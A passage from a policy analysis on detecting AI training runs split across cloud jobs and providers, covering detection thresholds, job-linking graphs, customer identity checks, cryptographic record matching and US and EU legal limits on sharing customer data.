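- combinations of both

It then divides each total by the time the jobs took. If the total reaches the legal threshold or the rate reaches a limit, the customer gets the label "to-be-inspected".

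The algorithm requires jobs to have exchanged data only if they ran at the same time. It adds up sequential jobs without evidence that one continued another's work. A company that trains forty unrelated models one after another would therefore look the same as a company that trains one model in forty stages.

### How to choose the thresholds

For a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the choices look like this:

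| Threshold | How Seferis and Fist choose it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total for one job | Well below the legal threshold, because small jobs add up | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total for several jobs | The legal threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rate | So low that a leading model would take three to four years | About 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Link speed | The speed of the best current connections between chips | Depends on the hardware |
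| Data exchanged | Model size times number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude | Perhaps 80 to 800 terabytes |

Performing 10²⁶ FLOP over three and a half years, or about 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, takes an average of about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Seferis and Fist give no figure for the data exchanged, so the last value is only an illustration. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If two copies exchange that much after each of a million updates, they exchange 800,000 terabytes in total. Reducing this by a factor of 1,000 gives 800 terabytes, and reducing it by a factor of 10,000 gives 80.

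### Four jobs at one provider

In the twelve-job example, each provider hosts four jobs, each using 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. The first algorithm labels all four as training because each uses ten times the minimum total FLOP, runs at about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and has fast links between its machines.

The second algorithm adds them up to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the legal threshold. But their combined rate is about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, five times the limit, so the provider flags the customer even though two-thirds of the run is taking place elsewhere.

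The method succeeded here, but the links between the jobs contributed nothing, and the provider learned only that the customer is large. Each of the four jobs exceeds the rate limit by itself, so the provider would have flagged this customer for any one of them, without adding the jobs together or measuring traffic between them.

### What the rate test costs

About 900 H100s running at top speed reach 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If the provider assumes that chips run at 40% of their top speed, reaching that rate takes about 2,300 of them. Every customer of that size goes on the inspection list, including companies that only serve finished models to users.

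Seferis and Fist think the burden of unnecessary inspections is acceptable because few companies can afford to train a leading model. Heim and colleagues also expect each provider to have few customers with enough compute to do so, but their example is a customer with about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, 900 H100s cost about $16 million a year. Many more companies can afford that, so the argument about small numbers doesn't apply to the customers the rate test would catch.

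The problem is worse under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which lowers the limit tenfold, to the combined top speed of about 90 H100s. That many chips fit in a dozen machines.

The algorithm also sets no minimum duration. A customer who rents 3,000 chips for one afternoon exceeds the rate limit and gets the same label as one who keeps them for a year. A provider could avoid this by flagging only customers who have also used at least 10²⁴ FLOP in total. A customer running at the rate limit would reach that total in about 13 days.

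Another remedy is to raise the limit. The table shows three settings for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with chips running at 40% of their top speed:

| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the limit | H100s needed to reach the limit | Flags one of the four jobs? | Flags all four, once linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 2,300 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 months | 5,300 | No | Yes |
| 100 days | 29,000 | No | No |

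The 18-month setting looks better than the one Seferis and Fist propose. It matches the longest time they expect a developer to accept, and it more than doubles the computing speed at which customers come under suspicion. A developer willing to wait two or three years could stay below that speed. A provider that uses this setting also has to identify which jobs belong together, because no single job in the example is large enough to be flagged.

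### Drawing a graph of the jobs

In the second algorithm, the provider checks every subset of a customer's jobs. This is impractical for all but the smallest customers. A set of *n* jobs has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 jobs have about a million and 50 jobs have more than 10¹⁵.

A graph avoids this problem. Each job is a point, and a line joins two jobs if they exchanged enough data or if one loaded weights that the other had saved. The provider then adds up the FLOP in each group of jobs that are connected, directly or through other jobs. With 1,000 jobs there are about 500,000 pairs, most of which will have exchanged nothing. The graph also removes the weakness with jobs in sequence, because forty unrelated models would have no lines between them.

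Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that uses this idea every day. It has run since October 2024 on a training platform with hundreds of internal users and partner companies, where engineers use it to find out why jobs are slow. Customers don't tell the platform how they have divided their rented machines among jobs, so the system works it out from network records:

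1. Each chip starts in a group of its own.
2. The software reads one minute of traffic records. Whenever two chips have exchanged data, it merges their groups.
3. Traffic between chips in the same machine doesn't pass through the network's switches, so some parts of a job still look separate. The software merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines.

In a test on 2,880 chips, the system found 19 training jobs, and the internal customers who owned them helped confirm the result. This is good evidence that grouping by traffic works inside one cluster. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on jobs in different clusters or on jobs that exchange updates only occasionally.

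The procedure has the advantage of not using the customer's name. Seferis and Fist run their second algorithm on one customer identity at a time, so if a developer has two accounts and the provider doesn't know they belong together, the algorithm never adds up the jobs from both. With a graph of all customers' jobs, the provider would see the connection first and could then ask who owns the accounts.

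The method needs some changes to work outside a single cluster. On a network used only for training, almost any traffic between two chips means they belong to the same job. But thousands of customers share the same storage service on a provider's general network, so a graph built from all traffic would link them all. The provider would instead have to link jobs that use the same stored files. If the jobs used another company's storage, the provider would again have only the size and timing of the traffic.

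A provider should also draw the graph with all jobs in it, and leave out the small ones only when it adds up the FLOP. In the system that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes, the copies of the model normally communicate only with the central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and does little computation. The first algorithm would probably label the synchroniser "non-training" and remove it, along with every connection between the copies.

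### How close training has come to exchanging no data

Seferis and Fist say their method fails if parallel jobs can train one model while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely. The experiments they cite used four servers with eight chips each, and models of at most a billion parameters. They expected a leading model's traffic to remain large and easy to detect even if it were cut by a factor of 1,000 or more.

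Covenant-72B has since cut average traffic about 2,200-fold compared with an exchange after every step. For the example model with 400 billion parameters, the same reduction would leave about 360 terabytes of traffic between two copies over the whole run. Whether the method detects this depends on what "a few orders of magnitude" means, because a threshold of 80 terabytes would catch it after about 22 days of a 100-day run, but a threshold of 800 terabytes would miss it.

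But the lower threshold could link unrelated jobs by mistake. Eighty terabytes over 100 days averages only 74 megabits per second, and two unrelated jobs at the same company could easily exchange that much if they share training data or backups.

Other methods use even slower connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tests training over links of 100 and 200 megabits per second, and lets copies average their weights in pairs instead of all together. A link of 100 megabits per second can carry at most 108 terabytes in 100 days. If a copy divides that among seven partners, each pair exchanges about 15 terabytes, which is below either threshold. A provider would therefore need to measure each job's total traffic with its group as well as its traffic with each partner. So far, the memory of single devices has limited the size of the models in these tests.

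None of these data volumes is close to zero. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports cutting traffic about 100-fold for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and at the scale of the example, the remaining traffic would still exceed either threshold. But the methods that send the least data now send so little that volume alone no longer separates a coordinated run from ordinary business traffic.

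The provider can still use timing. Seferis and Fist point out that copies exchange updates at regular intervals, which creates a recognisable pattern. Jiang and colleagues reconstructed the timing of each training step from network traffic to within 0.3%. They did this for a single job with 1,024 chips, but a provider could build such timelines for two jobs and check whether the jobs slow down, pause and resume together. With this evidence, the provider could set a much lower threshold for the amount of data.

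Merging comes closer to the case that Seferis and Fist worry about. They cite *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), in which researchers trained the experts for a mixture-of-experts model independently and then combined them with some final training. They add that the experiment was far smaller than a leading model's training run. Even if the method worked at full scale, the job that combines the experts would have to load all of them, so a graph that includes saved and loaded files would connect the jobs at that point. By then, the developer would have done most of the computation but would not yet have a finished model.

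Seferis and Fist argue for their method by listing the ways to split a run and explaining why each would cross one of their thresholds. They report no trial on real cloud records, so nobody knows how many coordinated runs the method would find, or how many innocent customers it would flag for each run it found.

### Following up a flag

The method ends by applying the label "to-be-inspected", and the provider or regulator decides what to do next. If the provider keeps the low rate limit, most flags will be for customers who have done nothing unusual, so the first steps have to take little effort. It makes sense to inspect groups of jobs linked in the graph before customers who are merely large.

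The provider can begin with its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes an audit in which a provider estimates the FLOP of each job, adds up the jobs for each customer, and compares the result with the chip-hours billed. If a customer paid for 10 million chip-hours and the listed jobs account for only 7 million, some jobs are missing from the total. The paper suggests reports twice a year, which is frequent enough to check a provider's bookkeeping but too infrequent to warn of a run in progress, since a 100-day run could start and finish between two reports.

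The next step is to ask the customer whether the jobs belong to one run, how much compute they use in total, and whether it has reported that total. For many honest developers, this would resolve the question in a day. A provider can compare the answers with what it knows about the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research lab that uses an unusual amount of compute. But they rate this check as weak, because a determined customer can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the use.

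If the customer says the jobs are unrelated and the provider doubts it, someone has to look at evidence from the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses one option, which is to re-run part of the declared work. An inspector takes a saved checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of the training with the customer's code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This can show that a job did what the customer declared, but it can't easily account for every operation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the work requires, and a customer might hide other work among the extra operations.

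To find linked jobs, the inspector could also compare model weights. In standard DiLoCo, all copies have the same weights immediately after an exchange. If checkpoints from two supposedly unrelated jobs are nearly identical, the jobs belong to the same run or started from the same published model, and later checkpoints would show which. Re-running a short stretch of each job's training would help confirm that the checkpoints came from those jobs.

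The provider normally has no right to see any of this material, so the customer would have to agree or a regulator would have to order it. A visit to the data centre would add little, because the provider already knows which machines the customer rents. Inspectors on site can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials and test whether equipment works. An inspector of training records should take similar care, and the inspector, not the customer, should choose which jobs and days to examine.

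While the questions are open, the provider has to decide what to do with the jobs. Heim and colleagues list several responses, from slowing a job or reducing its number of chips to stopping it and reporting the customer. They compare the milder ones to a bank holding a transaction for review. The four jobs in the example use about 11,600 chips, so at $2 per chip-hour, stopping them by mistake for one day would waste more than $500,000 of computing time. Heim and colleagues also want checking kept separate from enforcement. A provider could follow that advice by giving its evidence to the regulator and letting the regulator decide whether to stop a job.

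### Testing the system with known runs

A provider can't measure how well such a system works on its customers' jobs, because it doesn't know the right answers. Jiang and colleagues had this problem and used jobs from inside their own organisation instead. A provider that looks for coordinated runs could similarly plant its own. One team would open several accounts and train small models following a recorded plan, with some jobs in sequence, some in parallel and some merged at the end. Another team would run the monitor without knowing which accounts to look for.

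The test need not cost much. A planted run made up of two week-long jobs on eight chips each would cost about $5,400 at $2 per chip-hour, so twenty would cost about $108,000. The provider would have to switch off the minimum job size for the test, and the results would not show how jobs with thousands of chips behave. To study those, it could use the large split runs that developers have openly declared.

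The provider should report the share of planted runs it caught for each way of splitting a run. A small trial leaves a lot of doubt. If the monitor catches all of twenty planted runs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The trial should also include some types of run that the monitor's designers did not know about, as would happen in practice.

To measure false alarms, the provider needs jobs that it knows are unrelated. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows the general procedure for a monitor that looks for one large training run in a whole site's power use. It sets the alarm so that only 1% of simulated records without a large run trigger it, then measures how many simulated records with a large run do. The records without a large run still include small training jobs and fine-tuning, so the alarm doesn't respond to just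 any training. According to the paper, an overseer in real use would have to set the alarm with records known to be free of training, or with artificial ones made from observed records. A provider could make artificial pairs of jobs by matching one job's traffic with another's from a different month.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a graph. Among 1,000 unrelated jobs there are about 500,000 pairs, so the provider would draw about 5,000 false lines, with about ten touching each job. If the errors were random, these lines would connect nearly all the jobs into one group. To expect less than one false line, the provider needs an error rate below one in 500,000. It could get closer by requiring matches to last for weeks and by comparing only jobs above a certain size.

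Requiring a longer match delays the alarm, so the provider has to report the delay too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, for example, reports its classifier's accuracy for observation periods from 5 seconds to 2 minutes, and finds that a monitor could raise an alarm within 15 seconds without losing much accuracy. A monitor of linked jobs can't be that fast. If two copies exchange updates every 20 minutes, even ten exchanges take more than three hours.

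Alarms for a legal threshold should be judged by how much of the run is complete when they go off. The twelve-job run passes 10²⁶ FLOP after about 83 days, so an alarm on day 22 leaves two months for questions. An alarm on day 90 comes after the developer should already have reported the run.

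## Joining records from several providers

In the running example, each of the three providers counts 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the sum, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is above the threshold of 10²⁶. To find that sum, someone has to get comparable records from all three providers and know that the three customers are the same developer.

### Establishing who the customer is

The fullest proposal for identity checks is from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They want the US government to require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone who rents a very large amount of AI compute. The provider would collect:

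- the company's name, legal form, registered address and proof of incorporation
- a tax number or other unique identifier
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and every controlling owner
- an outline of what the compute is for
- where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer will rent it on

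The provider would check these details against government registers and keep a record of customers it turned away. Other providers could use that record too, because a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out.

Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a controlling owner is anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or has substantial control over it in some other way. For example, someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer indirectly owns 30% of the customer, so the provider has to record that person. If the same person is a controlling owner of customers at three providers, there is good reason to compare those customers' jobs. But an investment fund that owns 30% of each of three competing AI companies would also appear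 three times, even though those companies' jobs are unrelated.

Whether these checks catch a split run depends heavily on the amount of compute at which they begin. In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute used for models such as GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each provider in the example hosts twice that much, so all three would check the developer. In a comment to the US government later that year, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), they supported an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of it. The developer in the example reaches only 40% at each provider, so it would set off no warnings and might never have to say who owns it.

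The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never took effect, would have covered foreign customers of any size. According to Lawfare, providers would have had to identify account holders and their controlling owners, and report a large training run's expected compute, start date and end date. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* gives the deadline for these reports as fifteen days. Expected totals and dates let a monitor add up planned compute before most of it has been used.

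In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers. It cites Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This use became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The November 2026 export rule has since required operators to check whether customers have owners in the listed countries, but not elsewhere.

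### Where the match breaks

Even honest customers are hard to match across providers. One provider may have a contract with a parent company and another with its British subsidiary, or two clerks may spell the same name differently. Seferis and Fist would replace names with codes, but this works only if every provider uses the same code for the same customer. Providers therefore need a common source of codes, such as company registration numbers or the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier that banks use.

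A developer can use shell companies to keep providers' records from matching. If it sets up three companies with different directors and stand-in owners, each provider can collect every item on the list and the records will still have nothing in common. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to start in January 2024 would help, because it would require companies to tell the Treasury who controls them. But in March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

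The source of the money may be harder to disguise. Each of the three companies has to pay its provider about $56 million, which a new firm with no products or obvious income would have trouble explaining. Egan and Heim list unclear funding as a possible reason to report a customer to the government. They also think few enough companies rent compute on this scale for government investigators to make spot checks.

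When a developer rents chips through a reseller, the provider may have accurate records of the reseller but none of the developer. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider asks about onward rental, but the reseller must answer, carry out the same checks on its own customers and pass on the results. If one company in the chain fails to do so, the provider never learns the developer's name.

### What each record has to contain

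Identity only determines which records to compare. The records themselves can be short:

| Field | Entry at one provider in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and owners | Common codes | Matching customers |
| Operations | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four jobs | Adding up |
| Dates | Day 1 to day 100 | Calculating the rate, and telling parallel jobs from sequential ones |
| Outside traffic | Data sent and received each hour | Finding jobs that may exchange updates |
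| Endpoints | Network addresses at the other end | Seeing which provider or storage company the data went to |

If the records arrive monthly, the monitor can use their dates to get an early warning. After 30 days, the three providers' records total 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total is growing by 1.2 × 10²⁴ a day. At that rate it will pass 10²⁶ on day 84, which gives the monitor more than seven weeks to ask questions.

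The total is still only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Egan and Heim note that developers also use rented chips for experiments, and that their total compute can be two to four times that of the final training run. A developer whose final run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold, could therefore have a total of 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Traffic records help distinguish such a developer from one that has split a run across providers. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and network addresses might reveal parallel jobs at different companies, though they expect this to be difficult unless the companies share information. When two jobs connect directly, the amount of data one provider records as sent should match the amount the other records as received a moment later. A match can link the jobs even if the customers' names differ.

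When the jobs communicate through a storage company, the monitor learns little from the address, but the traffic volumes may still stand out. If each of the twelve jobs uploads its own update and downloads the other eleven, each receives eleven times as much as it sends, and this ratio stays the same for months. The storage company has better evidence, since it can see which accounts read the same files. But if it doesn't rent out AI chips, a monitoring scheme for compute providers probably wouldn't cover it.

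### Who adds up the records

A government body is the simplest choice. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the US Commerce Department. Providers would report to it without having to learn anything about each other's customers. The unit could demand missing records, investigate owners and follow up alarms. But its list of who is training what on rented chips would be valuable to spies and competitors, and foreign customers might not want an American agency to have it. A national body would also get records only from providers that its laws reach. If one of the three providers is abroad and doesn't report, the total comes to 8 × 10²⁵ and there is no alarm.

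Providers could instead set up their own clearing house. Seferis and Fist think providers may be willing to exchange records before any regulator exists. The clearing house's staff would see the records and tell members only about customers whose total was too high. It could start sooner than a government scheme and accept members from several countries, but it couldn't force anyone to join or report honestly.

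Some members of a clearing house would also have a conflict of interest. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers. Companies that train leading models would therefore help run the body that checks for unreported training, and they would have reason to want its records of their competitors. The staff would need to be independent of the members and subject to outside audits.

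Cryptographic matching avoids putting all the records in one place. The providers run a joint calculation on scrambled data that reveals only whether a customer's combined total is above the limit.

| Design | Who sees the records? | What do other providers learn? | Who can follow up an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Officials | Nothing | The same officials |
| Industry clearing house | Its staff | Which customers passed the limit | Members, within their contracts |
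| Cryptographic matching | Only the provider that made them | That a shared customer passed the limit | Nobody, until someone opens the records |

Competition and privacy law affect the choice. According to Heim and Egan, reports that go only from companies to the government raise fewer competition problems. The government body seems best for finding split runs, because it can compare traffic as well as totals and can request more information when a record looks wrong. Cryptographic matching makes the most sense where companies or countries would otherwise refuse to share anything.

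### Private set intersection

Cryptographic matching relies mainly on two calculations. The first, private set intersection, finds the customers that two providers have in common without revealing their other customers.

Replacing each name with a fixed code would not keep the names secret. Few companies can afford thousands of chips, so a provider could work out the code for each of them and look for it in a competitor's list. Private set intersection prevents this by having both providers scramble every entry, each with its own secret key.

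Suppose provider A has customers 5 and 6, and provider B has customers 5 and 8. The providers agree on the prime number 23. A's secret key is 3 and B's is 7. To scramble a number, a provider raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. For example, A turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, and 125 divided by 23 leaves a remainder of 10.

1. A scrambles its list, 5 and 6, into 10 and 9, and sends the result to B.
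2. B scrambles these numbers again, which gives 14 and 4, and returns them in the same order.
3. B scrambles its own list, 5 and 8, into 17 and 12, and sends the result to A.
4. A scrambles these numbers again, which gives 14 and 3.

The number 14 appears in both results, so A knows that its first customer, number 5, is also a customer of B. A doesn't learn that B's other customer is number 8. The method works because the order of the keys doesn't matter, so (5³)⁷ is the same as (5⁷)³. With a prime as small as 23, anyone could find the keys by trying them all. Real systems use numbers large enough to make this impractical.

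A provider can still cheat by adding names to its list. If provider B lists every large AI company, it will find out which of them are provider A's customers. An auditor would have to check that each entry matches a real contract.

Heim and Egan propose this method for customers close to the threshold. A provider would learn whether such a customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, which would be a useful warning, but it would not learn the customer's total. In the example, 40% of the threshold may not even count as close. The calculation also has to include all three providers, because any two of them have only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP between them.

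### Secure summation

Secure summation lets several parties add up their figures without showing them to each other. Each of the three providers has a count of 4, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. It splits this count into three random-looking numbers that add up to 4, ignoring the hundreds digit. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two providers.

| | Given to A | Given to B | Given to C | Sum without the hundreds |
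|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count of 4 | 61 | 15 | 28 | 4 |
| B's count of 4 | 37 | 90 | 77 | 4 |
| C's count of 4 | 8 | 52 | 44 | 4 |
| Column total without the hundreds | 6 | 57 | 49 | 12 |

A sees 61, 37 and 8, and learns nothing from them about the other two counts. Each provider then adds up its column, drops the hundreds and announces the result. The announced totals, 6, 57 and 49, add up to 112, or 12 without the hundreds. The customer has used 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the limit of 10 × 10²⁵.

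If everyone learns the total, A can subtract its own 4 and work out that B and C have 8 between them. With only two providers, each would learn the other's exact figure. The providers can avoid this by keeping the column totals secret and using them in a further joint calculation that reveals only whether the sum is above 10. Standard cryptographic methods can do this, although they need more communication than a simple sum.

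With dozens of providers, it would be easier to send the random-looking numbers to three separate organisations, such as a regulator, an auditor and a university. None of them could reconstruct a provider's figures without the other two.

Both methods have worked in practice. Google has combined them to compare its list of people who saw an advertisement with a shop's list of buyers, revealing only the number of people on both lists and the amount they spent. In Boston, employers have used secure summation to pool payroll figures for a study of the pay gap between women and men. Joining compute records is harder because a customer hiding a training run has a reason to use different names with different providers, unlike the people in the Boston payrolls.

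Cryptography cannot correct false identities. If the developer appears as customer 5 at A, customer 6 at B and customer 8 at C, the calculation correctly finds no match. Similarly, if C does not take part, the sum is 8 and the answer is "no", with no sign that a third of the run is missing. B could also enter 1 instead of 4, and the secrecy that protects its customers would also hide the false figure. A regulator would therefore need the power to inspect a sample of the original records.

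Traffic is harder to match this way than identity, because two traffic records from the same run may differ by a few seconds or a few per cent, and so can't be matched exactly as identity codes can. Private methods for inexact comparison exist, but they take more computation, and limiting what they reveal is harder. A first version would probably match only customers and totals, and an alarm would give a regulator reason to ask for the traffic records.

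### How many providers matter

Seferis and Fist's figure of fewer than ten providers is close to the dozen or so companies in Transformer's article, if it is read as a count of those that can host a whole run. But a company needs only about 2,900 H100s to host one of the twelve jobs, and the number of companies renting out AI chips has grown quickly.

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* (2025), a survey of this market, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024, and rated 84 of them. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), three of the survey's seven authors, say it covers 95% of the market by volume. Many of the 209 must be too small to matter here.

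"Neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, took in $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). The twelve-job run would cost about $170 million, or roughly 2% of that quarter's revenue. Neoclouds could therefore host the run between them without involving any of the largest cloud companies.

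The cloud market as a whole is still concentrated. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63% of it, and only nine of the top 40 providers were neoclouds. But these figures cover all cloud infrastructure, most of which is unrelated to AI. In the first quarter, neoclouds had just 5% of the total market but a "substantially larger share" of its AI-focused parts, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars*.

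A scheme with ten members would therefore cover most of the market and be a sensible start. It would work less well against a developer trying to avoid it, who could use any company that hasn't joined. Even 5% of the neoclouds' revenue in that quarter would be $450 million, more than twice the cost of the run.

### How low to set the reporting floor

The scheme also has to include smaller customers as the number of providers grows. If providers report only customers whose compute use exceeds a floor, a developer could in theory stay just below it at every provider. The largest run that could go unreported is the floor multiplied by the number of providers. With a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 10²⁵ FLOP for ten providers, a tenth of the threshold, and about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 209 providers, twice the threshold.

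The second case is a theoretical worst case. It would mean training one large model on 209 separate clusters of about 290 chips each, while Covenant-72B's training never included more than 20 participants in a round. The first case is closer to what researchers have already shown.

Seferis and Fist use 10²⁴ as the minimum for a single job. A reporting threshold of that size should apply to a customer's total compute at one provider over roughly the previous 18 months, because the customer could otherwise run any number of smaller jobs without being reported.

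A lower floor also brings in many more ordinary customers. The neoclouds' 2025 revenue was a little over $25 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so at most about 18,000 customers could have spent that much with them.

| Floor for one customer at one provider | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost | Most neocloud customers who could have reached it in 2025 | Largest unreported run at ten providers |
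|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14,500 | $69 million | 360 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $14 million | 1,800 | 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | $1.4 million | 18,000 | 10²⁵ |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | $140,000 | 180,000 | 10²⁴ |

The real numbers of neocloud customers are certainly much lower, because a few very large customers account for much of the spending, but customers of the big cloud companies would add to the total. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. If they are right, lowering the floor from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would add few customers. Providers could check this against their billing records.

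A floor of 10²⁴ FLOP seems about right for a threshold of 10²⁶, and it fits how providers already sell compute. Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. In 100 days, 512 H100s do about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so many customers above the floor would be dealing with a salesperson who could ask for KYC details. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would need a floor of about 10²³ to give the same protection, and the scheme would then collect records on customers with only four machines.

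For compute below the threshold, Heim and Egan also suggest that American providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region, without naming customers. These reports would reveal very little about ordinary customers. A sudden rise in small jobs from one country could be a sign of structuring, or of developers there sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training.

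It would also reveal very little about a single run. At $2 per chip-hour, the neoclouds' revenue in late 2025 corresponds to about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP every six months, and the twelve-job run would be less than 1% of that. The run might be noticeable in the figures for a small country but would not be in those for the United States. Regional totals could still show where compute use is growing fastest, and therefore where a lower floor for named customers would be worth the extra records.

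## Legal obstacles to joining up the records

To combine records, providers have to pass information about their customers to another company or to a government. In the United States, a provider may generally give a customer's records to another company, even a competitor, but may not volunteer them to a government agency.

### Contents and records in US law

The rule comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out AI chips appears to fit that description. Section 2702 of the Act, which FindLaw publishes in full, distinguishes between the contents of customers' communications and other records about the customers. For a training job, the contents would include the code, training data, weights and updates. Without the customer's consent, the basic position is:

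| What the provider hands over | To another provider | To a US government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, FLOP total and dates | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Size, timing and destination of traffic | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Code, training data, weights or updates | Forbidden | Forbidden |

It is unclear how the law would classify a fingerprint of a model's weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint, but someone has to process the contents of the weight files to calculate it.

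A provider may give records to an agency in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or when it needs to do so to protect its own rights or property. The second exception helps when someone steals computing time, but not when a developer splits a run across jobs and pays for them.

An agency can also force a provider to disclose records under section 2703. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as the customer's name, payment method and session times. For traffic logs, the agency normally needs a court order, which it gets by giving specific facts that show the logs are relevant to a criminal investigation. It can do this when it already has a suspect, but not when it is searching for one among thousands of customers. Outside export control, there may be no crime to investigate, because California and New York punish violations of their AI laws with civil penalties.

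The simplest way round the ban is for a provider to require every customer with a very large order to consent to reports, although a developer with something to hide would then look for a provider that didn't require this. Congress could instead add an exception, as it did for the reports of child sexual abuse material that providers must send to a national centre. A state can't do the same, because federal law overrides state law.

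### How much a government may collect

Even if Congress allowed the reports, they would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Two older Supreme Court decisions support the case for allowing them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld rules that make banks report large cash transactions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that customers have no protected privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them.

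The Court has since limited this principle. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required the government to get a warrant for a week of a phone's location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A company's FLOP total reveals nothing comparable, so this decision probably wouldn't prevent compute reports.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) matters more, because it protects the business that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Supreme Court struck this down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. In 2019 a federal judge relied partly on that decision to temporarily block a New York City law that required Airbnb and a similar company to submit data on their hosts every month.

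A compute scheme that collected traffic logs on every customer would resemble the New York law. A short report on a few very large customers, with a right to object, would be much closer to the bank reports that the Court accepted. Congress would also need to authorise the collection clearly. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), an appeals court found that a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation did not allow the government to collect the phone records of nearly every American.

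### European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so it covers the names, birth dates and home addresses collected in KYC checks but not normally a company's FLOP total. A provider may share these personal details if EU law or a member state's law requires it, or if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests. A duty under American law does not meet the first condition. A scheme that exchanged company registration codes and kept owners' details with the original provider would avoid much of the problem.

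The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data as well. Article 32 requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from getting such data held in the EU if the access would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, the provider may comply only if, among other things:

- the foreign legal system requires orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example by linking them to particular suspects or violations
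- a court there can review the provider's objections
- that court can take the provider's interests under EU law into account

The provider must then hand over as little data as possible and normally tell the customer first. A US demand about one suspected developer might meet these conditions. A standing order for monthly reports on every large customer almost certainly would not, because it isn't specific. An agreement between the EU and the United States would remove this obstacle.

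Neither law prevents EU governments from requiring reports for themselves, provided they pass a suitable law first.

### Competition law

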